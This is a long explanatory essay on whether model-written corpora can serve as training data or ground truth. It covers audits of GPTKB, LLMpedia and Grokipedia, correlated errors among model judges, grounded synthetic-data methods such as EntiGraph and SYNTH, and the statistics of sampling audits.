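A translation model trained on little Greenlandic produces faulty sentences, and someone who can't read them posts them on Wikipedia. A developer then collects the page as an example of Greenlandic, and the next model is trained on it. People can use that model to write more pages that look convincing to anyone who doesn't know the language.

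This is mainly inheritance, because it adds faulty text without deleting what Greenlandic speakers wrote. But it can also make local knowledge a smaller share of the edition. Each article translated from English adds facts that English speakers already recorded, while people in a Greenlandic village still have to write down what only they know.

Keeping the original data, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend, helps small languages less than it helps English. Developers have huge archives of English from before chatbots, but a small Wikipedia may never have had much reliable text to keep. The magazine estimated only how much machine translation was on the pages. To find out how much it harms later models, researchers would have to train two models, one with the translated pages and one without, and have fluent speakers compare the results.

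Closing an edition stops new faulty pages from appearing there, but the old ones remain in any corpus developers had already collected. It also removes a place where speakers could publish better text.

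## Whether a model-written corpus can serve as ground truth

People can use a generated corpus for training, but also as ground truth, a reference they treat as correct when judging other statements or models. For example, a company can publish one as an encyclopaedia, and a researcher can draw questions and answers from one to grade other models.

### What ground truth has to provide

Ground truth need not be perfect. Law students and a legal team wrote the 1,042 test questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), and three specialists reviewed them. One answer option still reads "thirty percent (10%)". A few errors like this do little harm if their rate is known and they are independent of what is being judged.

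The acceptable error rate for an answer key depends on the models being compared. A key that is wrong on 2% of questions can separate a model that gets 60% right from one that gets 80%, but not reliably 97% from 98%. Scores can be corrected if the key's error rate is known. If a model's accuracy is *a*, the key is wrong on a share *e* of questions, and the model never repeats the key's mistakes, its expected score is *a*(1 − *e*), so dividing by 1 − *e* recovers its accuracy. The correction fails if the model tends to repeat the key's mistakes, because those mistakes then raise its score.

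How much each requirement matters depends on how the corpus is used. A training target can contain many errors and still improve a student model's average scores, though the student may also learn the false claims. For an answer key, independence matters most. People consult a reference work about one fact at a time, so an average error rate doesn't help them much unless they can tell which statements are wrong. A corpus can also serve as a record of the claims a model tends to generate. False statements are then useful data, and the corpus only has to match what the model would output if prompted again.

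### A hundred million assertions from GPT-4.1

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined GPTKB v1.5, a database that some of them had helped build from GPT-4.1's parametric knowledge. A program prompted the model for facts about one subject, each written as a subject, a relation and an object, and then repeated the process for every new name that appeared in the answers. This produced over 100 million assertions about 6.1 million subjects and cost more than $14,000.

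To check the assertions, the researchers sampled 100 from each layer, a group of subjects the same number of steps from the start. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label each assertion true, plausible or false based on five search results. About 75% were true, 5.5% were plausible and 19.5% were false. By comparison, GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Accuracy stayed about the same from layer to layer, even though fewer of the subjects in deeper layers had a Wikidata entry (43% on average). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge extends well into the long tail. Models answer fewer questions correctly about rare facts, which seems to conflict with this conclusion, but researchers choose the facts in those tests, whereas the model chose them in GPTKB. GPT-4.1 could safely state that an obscure village is a village and name its country,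 and the two most common relations in the database are what kind of thing a subject is and where it is located. The audit could also have missed a moderate decline, because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The share of true assertions ranged from 67.5% for sports to 75.7% for locations. Politics had the highest share of false assertions, 27.3%, which Ghosh and colleagues link to polarised political discourse. But the politics percentages match 8 true and 3 false assertions out of 11, so the sample may have been too small for the high false share to need an explanation.

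The researchers also inspected 50 assertions they couldn't confirm. In 32, the object was wrong; for example, the database lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. Nine had subjects that were nonexistent, ambiguous or very obscure, and nine had a garbled relation, probably because the program had merged relations that only looked alike. Some of GPTKB's errors therefore come from how the team built it.

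GPTKB is also an imperfect record of what GPT-4.1 believes. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse must be true, but the database contains both directions for only 16% of its spouse statements. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to complete 100 of the missing reverse statements, it named the right person 9% of the time, gave no name 13% of the time, and hallucinated the other 78%. An entry in GPTKB shows what the model wrote in reply to one prompt, and the model may contradict that entry when the question is reversed.

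### An encyclopaedia written from memory

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write whole articles without search. GPT-5-mini started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote one on each suitable subject it had linked to, until it had written about a million. DeepSeek and Llama models wrote about 120,000 each, and smaller runs on chosen topics brought the total to roughly 1.3 million. The project cost about $3,500, not counting the researchers' own computers.

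For the audit, a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with evidence. The search for evidence used only the subject's name, so false claims couldn't influence the results. GPT-4.1-nano marked a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicted it, and as unverifiable if the evidence didn't settle it. In a random sample of 1,000 articles written by GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. The researchers searched vetted websites for the other 433 and found usable pages on 311 of them.

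| GPT-5-mini articles | Number checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the start | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample, checked against Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample, missing from Wikipedia | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The last row leaves out the 122 subjects for which the search found no usable page. Some of these subjects may not exist. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) warn in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the project's website, that the method can produce articles on hallucinated subjects. If all claims about the 122 subjects count as unverifiable, the supported share beyond Wikipedia falls from 57.6% to about 41%, and the share for the whole random sample is about 57%.

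### What an unverifiable claim should count as

Saeed and Razniewski also report precision, the share of supported claims among those that the evidence settles. For the claims checked against Wikipedia, it is

$$\frac{68.4}{68.4+1.2}\approx 98\%$$

The paper reports 97.1% because it averages the precision of individual articles. Either way, dropping the unverifiable claims makes an encyclopaedia with support for two-thirds of its claims look almost free of error. Precision also hardly changes with distance from the start, falling from 97.9% at one link to 96.5% at six, while the supported share falls by 38 percentage points.

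Saeed and Razniewski infer that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, and that the available evidence just doesn't cover what it knows. The audit can't establish this, because a source refutes a claim only by stating something incompatible with it. If an article gives the wrong birthday for Ingrid Moe, the geologist from the earlier examples, a biography with the right date refutes it. If the article invents a prize for her, hardly any source will mention that she never won it, so the prize counts as unverifiable. Models also fabricate most where few documents exist, which is where an auditor finds the least evidence. The companion paper states more cautiously that the evidence can't separate real knowledge from plausible hallucination.

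Some unverifiable claims are certainly true. Of ten claims in an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four and didn't address the other six. Other websites then supported five of those six. If a share *v* of all the unverifiable claims is true, the accuracy of the articles that Wikipedia covers is

$$68.4\% + 30.5\%\times v$$

This gives 68% if none of the unverifiable claims is true, 84% if half are, and 98% if they are true as often as the claims the evidence settled. Nobody has measured *v*, and dropping these claims amounts to assuming the highest of these three values.

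The best way to handle an unverifiable claim depends on how the corpus will be used. An answer key should leave out questions that depend on the claim, because their answers can't be graded reliably. A reference work should mark it as unsupported. Developers preparing training text have the most reason for caution, because a model trained on the text learns unverifiable claims just as it learns verified ones.

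The choice of labels probably explains much of the gap between the two audits. The judges marked 19.5% of GPTKB's assertions and 1.2% of LLMpedia's claims as false, but GPTKB's judge had no label for a lack of evidence. The shares not marked as true or supported are much closer, at 25% and 32%, although the models and the kinds of text also differ. LLMpedia's figure is also uncertain because a human checker disagreed with GPT-4.1-nano on 4 of 33 claims it had marked as supported. Each of those 33 represents about two percentage points of all the claims, so if even one was false, the false share would rise from 1.2% to about 3%.

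### Grading with a flawed key

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 questions and answers from a model-written corpus as a test, and 750 of the answers are correct. A model that answers every question correctly scores 75%, because the answer key is wrong on the other 250. A copy of the model that wrote the corpus scores 100% if it repeats all its original answers, including the wrong ones.

A model's score against any key is

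$$\text{score} = P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both wrong, same answer})$$

A poor model can therefore score higher than a perfect one, even if it isn't a copy of the model that wrote the key. Suppose it gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, all of them among the 750 that the key has right, and repeats the key's mistake on 150 of the other 250. It scores 85%, while a perfect model scores 75%. Knowing that the key is 75% accurate isn't enough to correct the scores, because the correction also depends on how often each model repeats the key's mistakes, which can't be measured without a correct key.

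Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same distortion with real models. They used the answers of each company's most accurate model as an answer key to grade the other models. Each key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

### How often models make the same mistake

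Using a key from a different company's model may not solve the problem, because different companies' models can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from MMLU, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies, so better models may be less useful for checking each other.

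Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. If a test's answer key is wrong, models that all give the true answer are counted as making the same error, and accurate models would do this most often. Multiple-choice questions can also produce agreement because they give every model the same plausible wrong options. When three models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation without options to choose from, they invented three different ones. Agreement on an open question is better evidence that the answer is correct, unless the models share a default guess, such as linking little-known Norwegians to Oslo.

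The Colombian law test shows the same problem in a specialist field. Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models its 305 multiple-choice questions without search. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that figure is the share choosing the most popular wrong option, questions that only one or two models missed would raise it. Some shared errors also came from questions that referred to a document the models were not given.

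A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. The models averaged about 75%, so a vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their mistakes had been independent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model to trust.

### What a vote is worth

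Researchers often use several models as judges, on the theory that their individual mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For *k* judges with an average correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

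$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. Kohli had deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the panel would probably make fewer mistakes on clear factual questions. However, the lack of independence also appeared in a test that involved choosing between two responses.

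*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which some common cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Voting can thus remove scattered guesses about a birthday, but not a misprint that every model learned from the same web page.

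Requiring more than a simple majority helps when a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models on four tasks to work out how many approvals to require in such cases. For niche knowledge, a strict threshold also rejects true facts that only one model has learned. When three models each wrote 120,000 LLMpedia articles from the same starting point, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. GPT-5-mini's claims were supported 88.6% of the time on those shared subjects and 78.6% of the time on a sample of the others. Keeping only what all the models agree on would make a corpus more accurate mainly by limiting it to subjects that Wikipedia already covers well.

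### Grokipedia

The largest model-written reference work in public use is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. It had about 885,000 articles at launch and now has over six million. Its model, Grok, writes partly from existing sources. According to Musk, as reported by Fortune (2025), it takes a source such as a Wikipedia page, labels what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites the page accordingly. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that articles carrying Wikipedia's licence were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia originals.

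Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia with articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory on the same 1,000 subjects, chosen from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims and refuted 1.8%, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for GPT-5-mini. Evidence from other websites narrowed the gap in support to about three percentage points. Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long, so the ten claims taken from each may have covered more obscure details. Saeed and Razniewski were also testing their own system against a competitor. Grokipedia still did poorly for an encyclopaedia that can consult sources, given that these are some of the best-documented subjects. In a random sample of subjects, 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims were supported.

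*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia had a smaller share of citations to academic work and journalism, and a larger share to user-generated content, think tanks and advocacy groups. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources, but they examined the launch version and classified whole websites, while *Epistemic Substitution* classified each cited work in articles from September 2026. Neither method shows whether a citation supports the sentence it follows. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, checked this in a selection of articles and found that where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's, the new material often had no references, had citations that didn't support it, or was misleading.

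People can sometimes settle claims about themselves that no auditor could. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports 32 errors in a 5,600-word Grokipedia article about its author, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact. Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. A second Grokipedia article combined Adair's career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Both articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's 700-word article had no errors but left out some important parts of Adair's career.

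A model can also repeat false statements from its sources. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a Grokipedia article that claimed her Stanford research team had censored 22 million tweets. Grok had taken the claim from someone who was already spreading it.

Readers can propose corrections to Grokipedia, and Grok decides whether to accept them. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found no decisions after 24 April 2026 in a sample of 34,519 pages, and about 13,000 suggestions were still waiting in August. The log of earlier decisions was also unreliable, because a mass rewrite in March had relabelled many accepted corrections as rejected. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

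Grokipedia's errors can spread through chatbots that search the web. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge*, the sociologist Taha Yasseri warns that people easily mistake fluency for reliability in such sources. A reader who finds the same claim in Grokipedia and in a chatbot's answer may take this as confirmation when the chatbot has only repeated Grokipedia.

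### The case for model-written references

The best argument for these works is coverage. Volunteers will never write about everything, and 43% of the subjects in LLMpedia's random sample have no Wikipedia article. Models can also correct some human imbalances. GPTKB records slightly more women than men among the subjects whose gender it gives, while Wikidata has about one woman for every five men. Adair found many errors, but thinks Grokipedia shows that AI is good at finding obscure details on the web, and that Wikipedia's editors could use AI for this. DiResta and Robertson expect that an AI-assisted encyclopaedia could cover notable people and events more broadly and deeply, particularly if people help edit it.

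Some evidence suggests that a flawed reference can prompt better human work. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more human edits. The increase was larger where the two versions differed more, perhaps because the differences gave editors something to check.

These benefits don't require anyone to treat the generated text as correct. An editor can use it as a list of leads, and a researcher can study the claims a model tends to generate. Saeed and Razniewski describe LLMpedia as a research artifact, not a reference encyclopaedia, since they checked only 2,010 of its subjects and no more than about ten claims on each. To use LLMpedia as a reference on Ingrid Moe, an editor would have to check every claim about her against documents that no model wrote.

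## Generating from sources and checking the result

Editors have less to correct if the generator works from human documents, an approach researchers call grounded generation. Suppose a library holds the only sentence recording that Ingrid Moe was born in Bergen, studied at the university there and worked for a mining company. A generator with this sentence in its context doesn't have to recall her birthplace. It may still add other facts from its parametric knowledge, and how many depends on what the developer asks it to write.

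### Writing from memory

Most of the facts in some early generated corpora came from the generator. In 2023, Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, mostly on textbooks that another model had written. According to *It's All Training*, Phi-1.5 matched the scores of much larger models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used a similar method to build Cosmopedia, which contains 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral. The developers varied the seed data, format and intended audience to cover many topics with few duplicates.

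Writing for a new audience doesn't add facts, though. A generator can explain fractions to children or to teachers because its training text explained them thousands of times, but it might repeat an error, such as putting Moe in Oslo, in every format. Lin, Berges and colleagues note in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) that learning facts was never a goal of the Phi models, which do poorly at it. Later Phi models included selected web text again.

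### Elaborating on a source

A developer can instead give a model a document and ask for new text about it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this with a method called EntiGraph. They started with 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and concepts in each document, then wrote about how pairs and triples of them were related. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short book can yield a lot of text. The method produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the originals.

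Training Llama 3 8B on this corpus raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books, answered without access to them, from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original books alone lowered its accuracy slightly. The improvement didn't depend on GPT-4's own knowledge, because a corpus from a much weaker generator also helped, though less.

False claims can enter when the generator describes a relation that the source doesn't state. The library's sentence doesn't connect Moe's university with her employer, but a generator that has to relate the two might write that the company recruited her there. The thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a later audit of 150 sentences from EntiGraph's text. The researchers judged 53% of them subjective and found that the source supported 94.4% of the rest (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%). However, they were grading their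 own method, and the figure leaves out the subjective sentences, which the student also learned from.

Lin and colleagues developed Active Reading, which gives the generator more freedom. The generator first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as a timeline, a quiz or an analogy, and then writes a text for each. They tested the method on 3,449 obscure SimpleQA questions whose answers were on Wikipedia pages. Llama 3.1 8B originally got 7% right. Training it repeatedly on the pages raised this to 16%, training on paraphrases to 26%, on generated questions and answers to 48%, and on Active Reading texts to 66%. The original model did as well as the Active Reading model when it had the right page in its context.

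They then applied the method to six million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting model answered 23.5% of the full SimpleQA test correctly, compared with 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B, which has about fifty times as many weights. In earlier experiments, recall of particular facts fell as the collection grew, but increasing the amount of ordinary pretraining text and raising the learning rate largely fixed this. One of the weaker intermediate models named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he had received in a different year. The page listed both the award and Hinton, so a student model can mix up facts even when its source is correct.

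Analogies and links to other knowledge can also lead the generator to add facts from memory. *It's All Training* criticises Active Reading for having no separate step to verify those facts.

### Rewriting a source

Rewriting requires less knowledge because the document already contains the content. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used a model with 12 billion weights to write 1.9 trillion tokens from web pages. The model rewrote pages as Wikipedia-style prose, and also turned the well-written ones into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. A fairly small model was enough because, as the researchers stress, they did not use it "as a knowledge bank".

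The main danger is that the model loses or changes details. It oversimplified long passages, so Su and colleagues split the documents into pieces of at most 512 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the task. But splitting can remove context the model needs. If a piece begins "She then moved to Oslo", the model has to guess who moved or leave her unidentified.

*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) trained small rewriters with rewards for better writing and for keeping the source's meaning, structure and approximate length. In a comparison of 30,000 documents with their rewrites, about 95% of the key points survived, and RePro left out up to 92% fewer points than methods that relied on instructions alone. But the test only checks whether points from the source survive, so it can't detect additions. A rewrite of the sentence about Moe could keep every fact and still add a prize that the source doesn't mention.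 The length reward discourages long additions, but it allows rewrites up to 25% longer than the source.

A model that rewrites a source faithfully will also repeat its factual errors. If the source wrongly gives Moe's birthplace as Bergen, the model can correct the spelling of "Bergen" but has no way to detect that the birthplace is wrong.

### Answering from a passage

The generator needs the least knowledge of a subject when it only has to answer a question from a passage, or recognise that the passage doesn't contain the answer. The SYNTH corpus of almost 80 billion tokens was built largely in this way, starting from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 came from a list of subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider most important, and the rest covered law, medicine and chemistry.

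One model wrote around a hundred questions about each passage, and another answered them with the passage and a similar one in its context. The developers wanted a fifth of the answers to be refusals, corrections or hedges, so they aimed 10% of the questions at negative results, 5% at absurd premises and 5% at ambiguity. False claims can still get into the answers if the answering model fills a gap from memory or takes a detail from the similar passage, which might describe a different geologist.

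*It's All Training* tested students trained only on SYNTH by asking them about 500 of the dataset's subjects. Another model split the answers into claims and checked each against the Wikipedia article. Precision, as in the LLMpedia audit, excludes claims that the article neither confirms nor contradicts. A SYNTH model with 600 million weights reached 79.3%, while the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens, reached 65.7%.

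The largest SYNTH model has 13 billion weights and uses about a billion of them for each token. Its precision was 81.7%, below the 82.6% and 82.9% of two web-trained models with a similar design. The differences are within the margin of error, but they contradict the paper's claim that SYNTH models had the highest precision in every size group. But the articles supported an average of 46% of the SYNTH model's claims, compared with 33% and 38% for the other two, even though it had trained on only 50 billion tokens.

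The questions covered subjects that SYNTH had drilled repeatedly. The developers therefore also tested 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the seed articles and compared the largest model with OLMoE, one of the two web-trained models:

| Model and subjects | Declined to answer | Precision when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, seed subjects | 20% | 82% |
| SYNTH, other subjects | 67% | 62% |
| SYNTH, other subjects never named in its corpus | 74% | 55% |
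| OLMoE, seed subjects | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE, other subjects | 7% | 81% |

On the 600 other subjects, the SYNTH model's attempted answers contained 596 contradicted claims and 960 supported ones, while OLMoE's contained 2,459 contradicted claims and 10,581 supported ones. The SYNTH model made fewer false statements because it declined so often, but when it did answer, its claims were less reliable. The refusals in its training data probably helped it learn to decline, although the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

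The developers also adapted the 600-million-weight model to telecommunications, a field closer to niche knowledge. They generated about 460 million tokens from technical standards and a selection of Wikipedia articles. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. The share of the model's claims about the standards that the documents supported rose from 21.5% to 38.8%, which left more than 60% without support. A Claude model graded the adapted model's answers to 50 questions, and the score rose from 27.8 to 67.8 out of 100. A developer who looked only at that score would have thought the model much more reliable than the share of supported claims suggests.

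### Questions about a television manual

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, compared human-written and generated training questions about a Samsung television manual. Professional annotators wrote 534 of the questions. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each wrote 416, with answers, from the same sections of the manual. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set and gave it the relevant section with each test question.

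| Training data | Hallucinations in 100 answers | Claims the manual supported |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13 | 90.8% |
| Human questions, answers corrected by hand | 14 | 88.1% |
| Human questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 13 | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o's questions and answers | 9 | 91.2% |
| Llama's questions and answers | 7 | 92.1% |
| Llama's, plus 100 refusals | 6 | 94.6% |

The generated data beat the crowdsourced data, but people wrote only the questions in the crowdsourced set and Llama wrote the answers, so the study doesn't compare model answers with human ones. The test was also small, and only the version with refusals gave significantly more good answers than the model without fine-tuning (91 against 75 out of 100).

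To generate refusals, Lewis and colleagues replaced the correct section of the manual with a random one and had Llama respond. The response was typically an apology and a statement that the section provided had no information on the subject. This pairs refusals with contexts that lack the answer. The student can detect that absence from the context itself, so no one has to guess which facts it has already learned.

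### Agreement and semantic entropy

A filter can remove some of the false claims that remain. The cheapest ones need no documents. A developer asks the generator the same question several times and discards answers that vary. Counting exact wordings would exaggerate the variation, since "born in Oslo" and "Oslo was her birthplace" make the same claim. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers by meaning first. If a share p_c of the answers falls in group c, then

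$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times where Moe was born and answers Oslo six times, Bergen three times and Trondheim once. The semantic entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same city, however they worded it, and 2.30 if they named ten different cities. A high value suggests the model is guessing. Lewis and colleagues point out that comparing the meanings of so many answers takes a lot of computation.

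A value of 0 shows only that the model is consistent, which it would also be if it had learned a misprint well. The measure also gets weaker after a model has made one false claim. Chakrabarti calculated it for unsupported claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models and found that it was 28–34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.255 for the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.167 for later ones. There were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones.

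One likely reason is that every new sample starts from the same false statement and tends to stay consistent with it. Chakrabarti didn't test whether semantic entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer. If it does, a threshold that depends on position might recover some of the lost sensitivity. Asking about each claim separately in a fresh context would remove the false statement's influence, but it would still measure only the model's own uncertainty. Chakrabarti concludes that better detectors will need an outside reference.

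### Judges, documents and experts

A second model can act as that reference, but models often share the same errors, and some are poor at the task. In the television study, correction by GPT-4o worked about as well as correction by hand. Correction by Llama 3 70B lowered the share of the student's claims that were supported to 82.0%, from 88.0% when the student was trained on uncorrected answers.

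A judge is more useful if it compares one claim at a time with a document. It can then check Moe's birthplace against the library's sentence without having learned the fact in training. If 100 of 1,000 generated claims are false, and the judge rejects 90 of them along with 45 true ones, 10 of the remaining 865 claims are false. The error rate falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

Splitting text into claims can itself cause errors. Lewis and colleagues found that splitting lists and headings produced nonsensical claims, which unfairly lowered some models' scores. In the SYNTH tests, refusals produced claims about the model's lack of knowledge. Counting the refusals would have raised the largest model's precision on unfamiliar subjects from 62% to 77%, so developers should evaluate refusals separately.

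Experts can find errors that can't be found by checking the supplied documents. A geologist may know that a mine closed before Moe supposedly worked there. But experts are expensive, and people disagree about what counts as an error. In the television study, three doctoral students in linguistics sorted answers into eight categories, and all three agreed only 63% of the time. They would probably agree more often on a plain question of fact. Because experts can't read a corpus of millions of claims, their time is best spent on a random sample and on the cases that automatic checks leave unresolved.

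### When there are few sources

Grounded generation works best on subjects with plenty of documents, which is where it is least needed. If the library's sentence about Moe gives the wrong birthplace, the generator will copy the mistake, and a judge that checks against the same sentence will approve it. An expansion like EntiGraph's could then repeat the error hundreds of times in different words, all based on that one sentence.

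If the library has nothing on Moe, a developer can't generate a grounded article or check an ungrounded one. More computing doesn't help, because somebody has to find a parish register, digitise an archive or interview a former colleague.

With only a few documents, it may be better to have the model retrieve them when someone asks a question than to generate a training corpus, because retrieval puts the original wording in the model's context. In the EntiGraph experiment, the original Llama model scored 60.4% with retrieval, while the model trained on the generated corpus scored 56.2% from memory. Combining training and retrieval gave 62.6%. On a test about company accounts, Lin and colleagues' best student model answered 27% of all questions correctly from memory, while the original model got 44% with the right documents in its context. Generated training text makes more sense when a model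 must work without retrieval or needs practice with a field's vocabulary.

### A procedure for a niche corpus

A developer who does decide to build a corpus could proceed as follows:

1. Collect human-written documents and record the author, date and origin of each. Treat documents that copy one another as a single source, and ask a specialist which to trust when sources conflict.
2. Extract the claims, one fact at a time. Give each a number and store it with the exact passage that supports it.
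3. Generate text only from those passages, in several wordings. Use short pieces that name their subject, start each text in a fresh context, and attach the claim numbers to every sentence.
4. Add questions that the documents can't answer, with responses that explain what is missing.
5. Split the generated text into claims again. Have a program compare names, dates and numbers with the stored passages, and a model from a different developer compare the rest. Remove every claim that its passage contradicts or doesn't support.
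6. Stop changing the corpus, then have specialists check a random sample of claims, using sources that the generator didn't see wherever such sources exist.

For Moe's birthplace, the record would contain the claim "born in Bergen", the library's sentence, its author and date, and a note that no independent source confirms it. If someone later finds a birth certificate from Stavanger, the developer can use the claim number to find and correct every sentence that repeats the error. The student learns only from the text, not the claim numbers, so if only one document supports a fact, some of the generated sentences should name that document, as in "according to the library's record, she was born in Bergen".

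Removing unsupported claims in the fifth step will also remove some true ones. The developer can give the removed claims to a specialist to investigate, and return a claim to the corpus once somebody finds a source for it.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose specialists check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. If the corpus has an error rate of p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest error rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

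$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%$$

If specialists check 300 claims and find no errors, the error rate is no higher than about 1%, with 95% confidence. In a corpus of a million claims, that still allows about 10,000 false ones. The upper limit for a sample of n claims without errors is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims without an error. If the specialists find one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three errors to about 2.6%.

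The calculation requires a random sample of individual claims. Checking ten claims in each of 30 articles would be easier but less informative, because errors tend to cluster within articles. If each article were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the specialists would in effect have made only 30 checks. If they found no errors, up to 9.5% of the articles could still be false.

The result also applies only to the corpus as a whole. If 5% of the claims concern very obscure people, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 are correct, the error rate for that group could be as high as 18%. A developer who cares about accuracy for that group needs a separate sample of 300 claims about those people.

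Specialists won't be able to settle every claim. If they confirm 280 of the 300 and can't decide on the other 20, the developer shouldn't leave out those 20 and report that the audit found no errors in 280 claims. All 20 could be false, which would be 6.7% of the sample. Specialists can also miss errors. If they notice only four in five, the true error rate could still be about 1.25% even if they find none in 300 claims.

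Correcting only the errors in the sample barely changes the corpus as a whole. The developer should use the claim numbers to trace each error to its cause, such as a bad source or a faulty instruction, and repair everything that cause affected. The next audit needs a new random sample. Repeating audits without repairs would eventually produce a clean result by luck. A corpus with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing any one audit of 300 claims, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such audits.
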